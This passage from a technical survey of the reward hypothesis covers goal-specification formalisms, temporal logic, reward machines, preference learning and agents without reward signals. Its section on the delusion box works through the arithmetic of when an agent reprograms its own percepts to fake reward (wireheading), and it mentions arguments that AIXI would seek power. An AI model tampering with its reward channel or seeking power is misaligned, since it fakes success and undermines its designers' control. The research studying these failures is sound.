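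Her goal also violates continuity. She ranks slow above staying in, and staying in above fast, so continuity requires some mixture of slow and fast to be exactly as good as staying in, but none is. If the chance of driving slowly is at least one half, the mixture is within the limit and delivers at least 4 parcels, so it is better. If the chance is lower, the mixture exceeds the limit and is worse.

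The best policy is to toss a fair coin between slow and fast, for an average of 7 parcels and 1 scratch. Under any utility function, this policy is worth the average of slow and fast, so it can't beat both. A penalty of 3 per scratch makes slow and fast worth 4 each, but then driving fast every day is also optimal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of goals that rewards depending only on state and action can't express in general. Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards can't express most risk-sensitive and multi-objective tasks.

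Alice may have reason not to want a limit of this kind, because it can make her forbid a plan she earlier allowed. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether there are any parcels today. Before the toss, the plan "drive fast if there are parcels" has an expected 1 scratch, so she allows it, and it delivers more than driving slowly would. Once she learns that there are parcels, driving fast has an expected 2 scratches, so she forbids it. She allowed the plan only because there might have been no parcels. Bowling and colleagues describe a weaker axiom, sequential consistency, that rules out such reversals, and they find it much harder to reject than independence.

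Alice might really have a fleet of a thousand robots and a budget for repairing a thousand scratches. She can send 500 out fast and 500 slowly, and deliver 7,000 parcels within the budget. Her limit then applies to the actual number of scratches across the fleet, not the expected number for one robot. A reward for the whole fleet, with a heavy penalty for going over budget, can express that limit. The original limit was shorthand for the fleet's budget, and it stopped making sense when applied to a single robot on a single day.

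### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. This claim about which abilities result from pursuing a reward is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether every goal can be expressed as a reward.

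A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to recognise nuts, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. It does not need a separate objective for each ability. Silver and colleagues suggest that in a rich enough environment almost any reward could lead to such a range of abilities. An agent that received 1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a company. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new openings and strategies in Go when its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. They do not guarantee that such learning would be fast, but conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will develop general intelligence in practice.

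A goal that reward can't express would refute the reward hypothesis but not this claim. To refute this claim, a critic has to find an ability that maximising reward wouldn't produce. Its defenders have to show more than that abilities are consistent with some reward, because, as Silver and colleagues concede, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They say they mean something much stronger. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is still so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues' paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. AlphaZero is specific evidence, but only for board games. A stronger test would be to fix a simple reward and an environment in advance and predict which abilities will appear. Without such a prediction, defenders can always blame a missing ability on an environment that was too simple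 or a learner that was too weak.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects reward maximisation as an explanation of language, learning, perception and much else. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that rewards drive intelligence but deny that a single number is enough. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward could account for knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language, but doubt that it could account for how humans use language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

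Their mathematical argument concerns weighted sums. Suppose a taxi has three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and punctuality. If Alice chooses weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4, so the balanced policy is never best.

But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state keeps track of both scores, Alice can reward each trip with the lower of the two, and the balanced policy then earns 4 while each extreme earns 0. The argument against scalar reward works only if she cares about averages over many trips. Tossing a coin between the extremes then averages 5 on each score, which beats the balanced policy, even though each extreme alone is worse than the balanced policy. This violates independence in the same way as the parcel example.

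Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, such as putting safety first and using punctuality only to break ties. These goals violate continuity, because no gain in punctuality can make up for even a tiny risk of a crash. But few people who say "safety first" mean it literally, since the taxi would then never leave its garage.

Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are about design. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has already been learning about each one. It can also explain which trade-off it made, whereas an agent with a single reward can report only that its action scored highest. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. These are good reasons to prefer several rewards, but they hold even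 if one reward could express the same goal.

### The evolutionary critique

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry, so the drives have no fixed exchange rate. Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that animals don't maximise a scalar reward, but they concede that having many drives doesn't prove it. A fixed formula can combine drives into one number, and if the state includes hunger, the value of food can depend on it. They base their argument on two of the axioms instead.

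Hamidi and Deacon argue that survival limits break independence. A bacterium has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt within bounds, and they treat these bounds as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget, which has the same structure as Alice's limit on scratches. But a lethal limit applies to the bacterium's actual temperature, not to an expectation, and a bacterium that maximised its chance of staying within every limit would satisfy independence. Only the fixed budget for risk breaks the axiom, and lethal limits alone don't imply that organisms have one.

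Hamidi and Deacon argue against completeness by observing that evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers. Each survives in its own niche, and neither is better. They conclude that survival is a threshold with no complete ordering, so no reward can represent it. But a threshold does provide a complete ordering, in which everything that survives ties for first place. And the lack of a ranking between species doesn't show that any single grasshopper has incomplete preferences. Their other claim, that evolution isn't one agent pursuing one goal, is more persuasive. They say they don't contest the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

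### Is the goal at fault, or the framework?

The reward hypothesis would be true by definition if we called something a goal only when it satisfied the axioms. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by stating the axioms as conditions and neither affirming nor denying the hypothesis. Whether a violation counts against the framework depends partly on what the framework is for. If Alice is designing a robot, she can revise a goal that makes her reverse her own plans, but a researcher describing how people or animals behave can't revise their goals, so a framework that excludes the Allais pattern may describe them wrongly.

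People can also disagree about where an axiom should apply. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's own choices are. With this bonus, tossing a coin between two equally good actions is better than taking either, which violates independence if the axiom covers the agent's own coin tosses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms. Alice's limit on scratches would still violate independence, because the coin that decided whether there were any parcels was part of the environment.

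Abel and Ho propose treating reward as the syntax of a goal and preferences over behaviour as its meaning. Two rewards then mean the same thing whenever they produce the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. A small change in the reward can also change its meaning by accident. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself each time she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises slower days, she earns the most reward by alternating between slowing down and speeding up.

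On this view, the axioms determine which meanings a particular syntax can express, and a goal that breaks them may need a different syntax. Abel and Ho list several candidates, including languages for constraints and for lexicographic goals. The view is useful to a designer, who should work out what she prefers before assigning numbers, but it leaves open whether a preference that depends on a coin that has already landed is worth expressing.

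The proposal also assumes that preferences can capture every goal. In 2024, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan called preferences just another language for describing goals and thought there were probably others. Abel and Ho now speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference. If the earlier view is right, the reward hypothesis doesn't cover some goals because they can't be expressed as preferences, whether or not the five axioms hold.

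## What do richer languages for goals add, and what do they cost?

If a goal depends on more than the current state, or breaks one of the axioms, Alice can write it in a language other than Markov reward. Researchers have proposed many such languages, mostly without asking how they relate. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them, including Markov reward, and determines for every pair whether one can express everything the other can.

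### Six alternatives to Markov reward

| Language | What determines a policy's score | A task for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula is true of the whole history | Keep visiting both rooms for ever, and never enter the cupboard |
| Reward machine | A discounted sum of rewards that depend on a finite memory | Always press a different button from last time |
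| Limit-average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | End up living in the right room, however long it takes to get there |
| Nonlinear objective | A function of the discounted sum | Press red with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for more |
| Multi-objective | A function of several discounted sums | Maximise the lower of two scores, for safety and punctuality |
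| Regularised reward | A discounted sum, minus a penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its probabilities over actions | Press either button, but don't choose at random |

A formula of temporal logic combines statements about single steps, such as "the robot is in the left room", using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time, including next, until, always (G) and eventually (F). The task in the table becomes

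$$\mathsf{GF}\,\text{left} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{GF}\,\text{right} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{cupboard}$$

"GF left" means that at every point in the history, a visit to the left room is still to come, so the robot can never stop patrolling.

A reward machine consists of a few memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. The XOR task needs only three memory states: no press yet, grey last, and red last. The robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its press moves the machine from "grey last" to "red last" or back. This is the same extra memory used to solve the task before, but it is now part of the goal, and the environment is unchanged.

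With nonlinear objectives, it matters whether the function is applied before or after averaging. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin each morning to choose between its two extreme policies, which score (10, 0) and (0, 10). Taking the lower score each day and then averaging gives 0, while averaging each score first and then taking the lower gives 5. Subramani and colleagues call the first an inner objective, where the function applies to single histories, and the second an outer objective, where it applies to the whole lottery over histories that a policy produces.

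An outer function can express the XOR task without any memory. Suppose the robot on the moving floor earns 1 for pressing red on the left or grey on the right, and loses 1 for the other two presses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two acceptable policies have totals of 10 and −10, and the other two have totals of about 0.53 and −0.53. An outer function that takes the absolute value of the total ranks both acceptable policies above the other two.

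### Comparing seventeen formalisms

For Subramani and colleagues, a goal specification ranks all the stationary policies in an environment, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They compare whole rankings because these carry the most information. Unlike Abel and colleagues, they also rank policies that choose actions at random. Alice may write a new specification for each environment, so the comparison doesn't test whether a single specification works in every environment.

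Several formalisms turn out to be equally expressive, which leaves eleven distinct groups:

| What Alice specifies | Formalisms in the group | What the group can also express |
|---|---|---|
| Any ranking of policies | 1 | Everything |
| Any numerical score for policies | 1 | Any score for lotteries, and whatever that can express |
| Any ranking of lotteries over histories | 3 | Any score for lotteries, and whatever that can express |
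| Any numerical score for lotteries over histories | 3, including outer multi-objective | All the groups below |
| The expected value of any score for histories | 3, including inner nonlinear | Reward machines, temporal logic, limit-average reward, Markov reward |
| Outer nonlinear function of one reward | 1 | Markov reward |
| Regularised reward | 1 | Markov reward |
| Reward machine | 1 | Markov reward |
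| Temporal-logic formula | 1 | None of the others |
| Limit-average reward | 1 | None of the others |
| Markov reward | 1 | None of the others |

Subramani and colleagues report that outer nonlinear reward, regularised reward, reward machines, temporal logic and limit-average reward can each express a task that the other four cannot. A designer therefore can't pick one that expresses everything the others can.

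These five extend Markov reward in two ways. Reward machines, temporal logic and limit-average reward add memory or a longer time horizon, but they still amount to an expected score for histories, so every goal they express satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Outer nonlinear and regularised rewards can express goals that violate one of those axioms, independence. If Alice wants red with a probability of at least one half and gives no credit for more, choosing between the red and grey buttons by a fair coin toss is as good to her as always pressing red. An expected score would make the toss worth the average of red and grey, so red and grey would have to be equally good, but Alice prefers red.

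In environments with finitely many possible histories, any ranking of lotteries that an expected score can't express must violate independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder whether the more expressive groups add much. The gains do look slight near the top of the table. Compared with rankings of lotteries, numerical scores for policies add only the ability to distinguish policies that differ only in states the robot never visits. Rankings of lotteries can express strict priorities, such as safety first with punctuality as a tie-break, which no numerical score can. Each level of safety would need its own interval of scores, and there are more levels than separate intervals on the number line.

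The order also depends on the restriction to stationary policies. Suppose one robot tosses a coin once and always presses the colour it gives, while another tosses a coin before every press. Both have a one-half chance of pressing red at each step, so their expected discounted counts of presses are identical. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward machine that gives 1 each time a colour is repeated yields an expected total of 9 for the first robot and 4.5 for the second. A formalism that uses only the discounted counts must rank the two robots equally. When policies are stationary, such formalisms are in the groups near the top of the table, because the counts then determine the whole lottery over histories. When policies may depend on history, these formalisms can no longer express everything a reward machine can, though the proofs that one formalism can't express another still hold.

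### Temporal logic against reward machines

Even very small environments are enough to separate these two languages. Suppose that at each step the robot either stays in its room or walks into the cupboard that locks for ever. Consider the policies that walk in with a fixed probability α at every step. The robot never enters if α is 0, but eventually enters with probability one if α is above 0. The formula "never enter the cupboard" therefore gives the policy with α = 0 a score of 1 and all the others 0, however small α is.

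No reward machine can produce this ranking. If the robot earns 1 for every step it begins in the room, and the discount factor is 0.9, its value is

$$V(\alpha) = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9\,\alpha}$$

This is 10 when α is 0, about 9.91 when α is 0.001, and 9.17 when α is 0.01, so the value approaches 10 as α shrinks to 0. The same continuity holds for any reward machine, because a tiny α makes an early entry unlikely and discounting means a late one has little effect on the value. So if all the policies with α above 0 tie, the policy with α = 0 must tie with them.

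Conversely, reward machines can express some rankings that temporal logic can't. Suppose the room has a grey, a red and a blue button, and Alice ranks "always grey" above "always red" above "always blue". Rewards of 1 for grey, 0 for red and −1 for blue produce this ranking, and a Markov reward is a reward machine with one memory state. In temporal logic, at least two of the three policies must tie, because each policy leads to exactly one history and a formula is either true or false of that history.

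Shao's *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025) nevertheless calls reward machines strictly weaker than temporal logic. The disagreement comes from the definitions. Shao treats a specification as a condition that a sequence of events either meets or fails. Reward machines are then equivalent to regular expressions, the patterns that text editors use for searching, and can recognise only finite sequences, so they can't require something to hold for ever. The three-button example doesn't count against Shao's claim, because a condition that sequences either meet or fail can't rank three options. Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies, where it matters that a reward can take many values.

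Even on Shao's definition, "strictly" seems too strong. Logicians have known since the early 1980s that temporal logic cannot express some conditions that involve counting, such as "press red at some even-numbered step", which a machine can check with one bit of memory.

Shao also cites a 2024 result by Le and colleagues, who showed how to translate temporal-logic goals into limit-average rewards if the reward can use finite memory. This suggests that the limits of reward machines come from discounting. In the cupboard example, the robot's long-run average is 1 if α is 0 and 0 otherwise, as the formula requires. Memory is still necessary because, without it, a limit average ignores anything that happens only at the start. Suppose two corridors lead to the same room and Alice prefers the upper one. Without memory, both routes have the same average. One bit of memory can record that the robot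 took the upper corridor, so that it keeps receiving reward for that choice forever.

### Several rewards, risk, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate show why one Markov reward can so rarely replace several. They prove that if a ranking of policies depends only on the policies' values under k separate rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce it only if a weighted sum of the k rewards does. This is because a policy's value under any Markov reward is a weighted sum of discounted counts. If that value can change only when at least one of the k values changes, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

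This excludes giving one score strict priority over another, maximising the lowest of several scores, counting how many targets a policy reaches, and maximising one score once another has reached a threshold. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as two rewards that rank all policies alike. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about societies in 1955. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because the policies in an environment can't produce every lottery.

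Skalse and Abate's results on risk concern people who would take a reliable 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring each total by its square root produces this preference, because the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Unlike a variance penalty, the square root satisfies independence. A Markov reward still can't express it, because one more point adds 1 to the score of a robot that has none and only about 0.05 to the score of a robot that has 100, so the reward for a step would have to depend on the running total. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can transform the total only by multiplying it by a constant and adding a constant. An inner nonlinear objective can express the square root directly.

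Modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", are about what the robot could do. Linear temporal logic considers one history at a time, so it has no operator for options the robot doesn't take. Computation tree logic, which Shao describes but doesn't use, treats the future as a branching tree and has operators for "on every path" and "on some path". It can express the rule as a single formula, which says that from every point on every path, some path leads back to the start. Unlike a list of traps, this formula works unchanged in any environment, though the robot still has to find out which states have a way back.

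### The price of expressiveness

Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. They don't prove this, and they say the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability needs further study.

Some of their equivalences also rely on resources that no computer has. To show that an inner nonlinear function of one return can express any score for histories, they choose rewards that make the return encode the entire history. With a discount factor of 0.1, and rewards of 1 for red and 0 for grey, the sequence red, grey, red, red has a return of 1.011. The function can then recover the history from the digits, but a computer that stores 16 digits can record only the first 16 presses. The table's placement of outer multi-objective reward holds only if Alice can use a separate reward for every possible combination of state, action and next state.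 With 20 states and 3 actions, she would need 1,200 rewards.

Temporal logic has a more specific problem, which is how to choose rewards that lead the robot to the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. Most methods translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks how far the history has gone towards satisfying it. The robot then learns from rewards in an enlarged environment, whose states record both the room and the state of the automaton. An early reward scheme from 2014 turned out not to guarantee that policy. Shao finds the later guarantees impractical, because some establish only that suitable settings exist, not how to find them, and others give needlessly strict bounds. Shao's own algorithm also guarantees that the robot eventually learns an optimal policy, and it needs less data than earlier ones.

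No algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of training for every temporal-logic goal. Suppose a robot can spend its life on either of two mats, and its goal is never to fall. One mat is safe, and the other covers a trapdoor that opens with probability p > 0 at each step. The safe mat scores 1 and the other scores 0, however small p is, because the trapdoor will eventually open. If p is one in a billion, a robot that trains for a million steps will almost certainly never see the trapdoor open, so it has no evidence about which mat is safe. Longer training doesn't solve this, because for any fixed amount of training, p can be small enough that the robot will probably never see the trapdoor open.

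With a reward of 1 per step on a mat and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would lose less than a ten-millionth of a point by choosing the wrong mat. Discounting prevents a reward machine from expressing "never", but it also means that mistakes the robot can't detect do almost no harm. Alice can get the same protection in temporal logic by limiting the goal to a fixed period, for example by requiring the robot not to fall in the next 1,000 steps. Finite variants of temporal logic do this, but they can't express goals that extend forever.

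### Learning goals from human judgements

Alice may recognise good behaviour when she sees it even if she can't write down her goal in any language. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips looked better and training a reward model to fit their answers. Subramani and colleagues point out that this method and many others assume a Markov reward, because the reward model assigns a number to one transition at a time.

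The assumption can make consistent judgements impossible to learn. Suppose Alice compares clips of two presses on the moving floor, and prefers every clip with two colours to every clip with one. A model that adds up a number for each press has to give the two mixed clips the same combined score as the two plain ones. If Alice compares each mixed clip with each plain one equally often, and the model uses the standard logistic formula to turn differences in score into probabilities, the best fit gives all four clips the same score. The model then predicts her choices no better than a coin toss.

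By 2023, a few researchers had tried to learn reward machines, temporal-logic formulas or limit-average rewards from data, but Subramani and colleagues called these efforts preliminary. Nearly all the temporal-logic work that Shao reviewed in 2025 starts from a formula someone has already written.

Chatbots also avoid much of the problem, because their reward models usually score a complete answer in light of the whole conversation, and the score can depend on anything in the text. In effect, the state is the history, so the Markov assumption excludes very little within a conversation. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, which regularises the training objective.

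People still teach the reward model to score single conversations, and training maximises the average score. Suppose Alice wants the most helpful chatbot that refuses at most one harmless request in a hundred. This limit, like the limit on scratches, applies to the policy as a whole, so no score for single conversations can express it, even if the score takes the whole text into account.

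## Can a framework do without a reward signal?

A language for goals lets Alice state what counts as success, but she must still get the goal into the agent. In the standard loop, the agent receives it through its senses, as a reward number in each percept. This is odd because the agent may be able to raise the number without achieving the goal. A thermostat that held a match under its own thermometer would register a warm room without heating one, and we wouldn't call that success. But AIXI's formula adds up the rewards the agent expects to receive, so it counts the equivalent trick as success.

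### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled the trick by splitting the environment in two. An inner environment produces percepts as usual, and a delusion box runs a program on them before they reach the agent. The agent writes this program as part of each action. Initially, the program leaves the percepts unchanged.

Suppose the robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by honest work, and let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it expects at least P per step. If it works honestly, it expects 0.5 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so at most 0.5P + (1 − P). The first figure is larger once P exceeds 2/3. For an honest average of r̄, the robot uses the box at the latest when

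$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. The robot doesn't have to blind itself, since it can overwrite the reward and leave the colour of the walls unchanged. They also argue that if the environment can alter the agent's program, a reward-maximiser with a box may behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

Replacing the reward with a test on observations doesn't help. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations pass such a test, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest success takes ten steps and three faked observations would pass, the agent cheats once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations programs the box to show it predictable ones. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than theorems, but the case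 against reward can be made with little more than the arithmetic above.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward, which reflects the true state of the world, from the observed reward, which the agent may have tampered with. The agent sees only the observed reward. Given this distinction, it seems natural to treat the observed reward as evidence about the goal and to define the goal by something else.

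### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the world, so a false view of them would have been no use to him. He proposes that an agent should do the same in two steps. It first infers a model q from its history h, and then calculates utility from the model's hidden states z:

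$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In Hibbard's main example, three hidden switches cycle through seven patterns, but at each step one particular switch has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent receives readings of two switches, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite both readings. This would gain it nothing, because its utility depends on the switch in its model, and it would lose information. With accurate readings, the agent can name the third switch without error. Without them, its first guesses are 99% reliable, and the reliability of later ones falls towards 50%. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its readings.

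The proof depends on the randomness. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its senses, so it has no reason to protect them. He also offers examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents.

A harder problem is that Alice must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's agent receives a description, such as "the variable that is not observed", and looks for a match. If the model contains two such variables, or none, the description doesn't determine what to maximise. To assign a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its learned model. Hibbard concedes that this can't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. Even then, the agent may match a description to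 the wrong thing. A robot that has never tampered with its camera has no evidence to distinguish "the walls are green" from "the camera shows green", so Alice's word "green" could refer to either. Hibbard's agent avoids this because it tries out the overwriting during its training.

A reward that may depend on the whole history can express any goal that model-based utility can, since the agent derives its model from that history. But Hibbard has Alice write the goal into the agent's design instead of its percepts, which the agent can alter much more easily.

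### AIXI with general utilities

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes a similar change to AIXI. It allows any continuous utility function over histories in place of AIXI's discounted sum of rewards, so percepts no longer need to contain rewards. One of Wyeth and Hutter's motives is an argument that AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, whatever form of reward its creators chose.

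"Continuous" means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a single payment of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. The condition also excludes some harmless goals, such as "never enter the cupboard", because a robot that has stayed out for a million steps may still go in. This version of AIXI therefore can't express that goal, although temporal logic can.

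With general utilities, we must also decide how to treat the probability that goes missing when programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts. Suppose pressing grey gives a utility of 0.66 for certain. Pressing red gives a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and a utility of 0.2, the worst possible, with probability 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of the probability is missing.

One reading is that the robot has a 20% chance of dying. Alice must then decide how much value to give a history that stops. If she gives it 0, red is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64, and the robot presses grey.

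Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to read the missing 0.2 as ignorance. The programs have failed to make a prediction, but something will happen. The mixture then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability among the possible results. To get a single number from this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for utilities of 0 or more is

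$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability, under ν, that utility is at least b. If the robot presses red, this is 1 for every b up to 0.2, because utility can't fall below 0.2, and 0.6 from there up to 1. The integral is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the robot presses red. The calculation assigns all the missing probability to the worst result. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

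For ordinary rewards, the two readings usually agree. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst thing that can follow any history is an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals Leike and Hutter's recursive value. The readings can differ if 0 isn't a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, one action gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. On the death reading, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3, so the agent takes a risk that it would refuse on the death reading.

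On the death reading, an agent that expects only negative rewards does better by dying. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in such agents. The Choquet integral removes this incentive because it never counts missing probability as better than the worst continuation. Also, if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, a program can approximate the best Choquet value from below, which isn't always possible on the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

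This version of AIXI can pursue many goals that a discounted sum of rewards can't express. On either reading, though, the agent maximises expected utility once histories that stop have a value, so it can't pursue a goal that violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A utility function over histories also doesn't prevent delusion. If Alice scores histories by the colours the robot sees, the robot will program the box to show green. She could penalise the actions that program the box, but she would have to know in advance which actions those are.

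### Agents that seek knowledge

Only one of Ring and Orseau's four agents, the knowledge-seeking agent, avoids constant use of the delusion box. Orseau had introduced it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. In the first version, its utility is minus the prior probability of its history at some future step, so it tries to bring about histories that it initially considered unlikely. When the hypotheses are all deterministic programs, an unlikely history is one that has refuted many of them.

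Such an agent gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program itself. Watching the output could teach it that the box works, but nothing about the inner environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate random observations, because a box that tossed coins would produce an endless supply of unlikely histories.

Later versions differ over this case. An entropy-seeking agent chooses actions whose percepts it can't predict, whereas an information-seeking agent chooses actions whose percepts it expects to change its beliefs. In the robot example, program A has 80% probability and program B has 20%, and the two predict different results from pressing the red button. Pressing it would show which program is right, and this is worth 0.72 bits to either agent. If a machine beside the button tosses a fair coin, watching one toss yields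 1 bit of entropy and no information about anything else. With one step left, the entropy-seeker watches the coin and the information-seeker presses the button. Missing probability can also mislead an entropy-seeker. In an example from Leike, the action it should explore scores 0.432, below the other action's 0.5.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI lacks the second property, as the example of the impatient robot that always presses grey showed. They differ because a knowledge-seeker never has to choose between exploring and collecting rewards. Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable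 environments, when each agent is judged by its own standard of value.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that their agent avoids inescapable traps. This makes sense, since an agent locked in a cupboard soon has nothing left to learn. But their agent can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect. If one of two identical doors in a flat leads to a trap, it has to guess like any other agent.

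Knowledge-seeking does not make the framework more expressive. The amount an agent has learned is a function of its prior and its history, so Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI covers it as a utility. It can't be a Markov reward on the robot's rooms and buttons, because pressing red is informative the first time but not the tenth. The agent is robust against delusion largely because learning is its only goal. If Alice wants her floors cleaned, the agent will clean them only while it can learn something from doing so.

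### Preferences as a target distribution

Active inference, which began as a theory of the brain, treats action as a kind of prediction. The agent has a distribution C over states, or in some versions over observations, that describes what it would like to encounter. It then chooses actions that make its predicted future resemble C. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the quantity it minimises, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions a:

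$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(s\mid a)\,\|\,C(s)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid a)}\,H\big[P(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the states that will follow. The risk term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/C), which is zero only when prediction and target match. The ambiguity term measures how unpredictable observations are in the predicted states, so it favours states that the agent can see clearly. A room so dim that green and blue walls look the same half the time has an ambiguity of log 2, or about 0.69. When the agent observes the state directly, this term disappears, and the risk splits into two parts:

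$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log C(s)\big] - H\big[Q(s\mid a)\big]$$

The first part is small when the agent expects states that the target makes likely. The second rewards it for keeping its future varied.

Suppose Alice's target is the right room with probability 0.9 and the left room with probability 0.1. The robot starts on the left and has one step. It can use the sticky door, which works nine times in ten, or a hallway that always works. The hallway's risk is log(1/0.9), or 0.105. The sticky door matches the target exactly, so its risk is 0, and the robot chooses it. The robot therefore prefers a gamble between the rooms to the certainty of either one. This violates the independence axiom, so no expected reward can reproduce its ranking.

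Alice probably didn't want the robot to fail one time in ten. Da Costa and colleagues show how to derive C from a reward R instead. They make C proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If the right room earns 1 and the left room 0, Alice's target corresponds to a β of about 2.2. The robot switches to the hallway once β exceeds 3.25, which corresponds to a target probability of about 96% for the right room.

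Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite β, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences earn the same expected reward, the agent picks the one that leaves its future most varied. But the best fixed sequence may be worse than a policy that reacts to what happens. The standard scheme scores whole sequences, then adds up the scores of all those that begin with the same action. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, and explain why it can fail over longer horizons.

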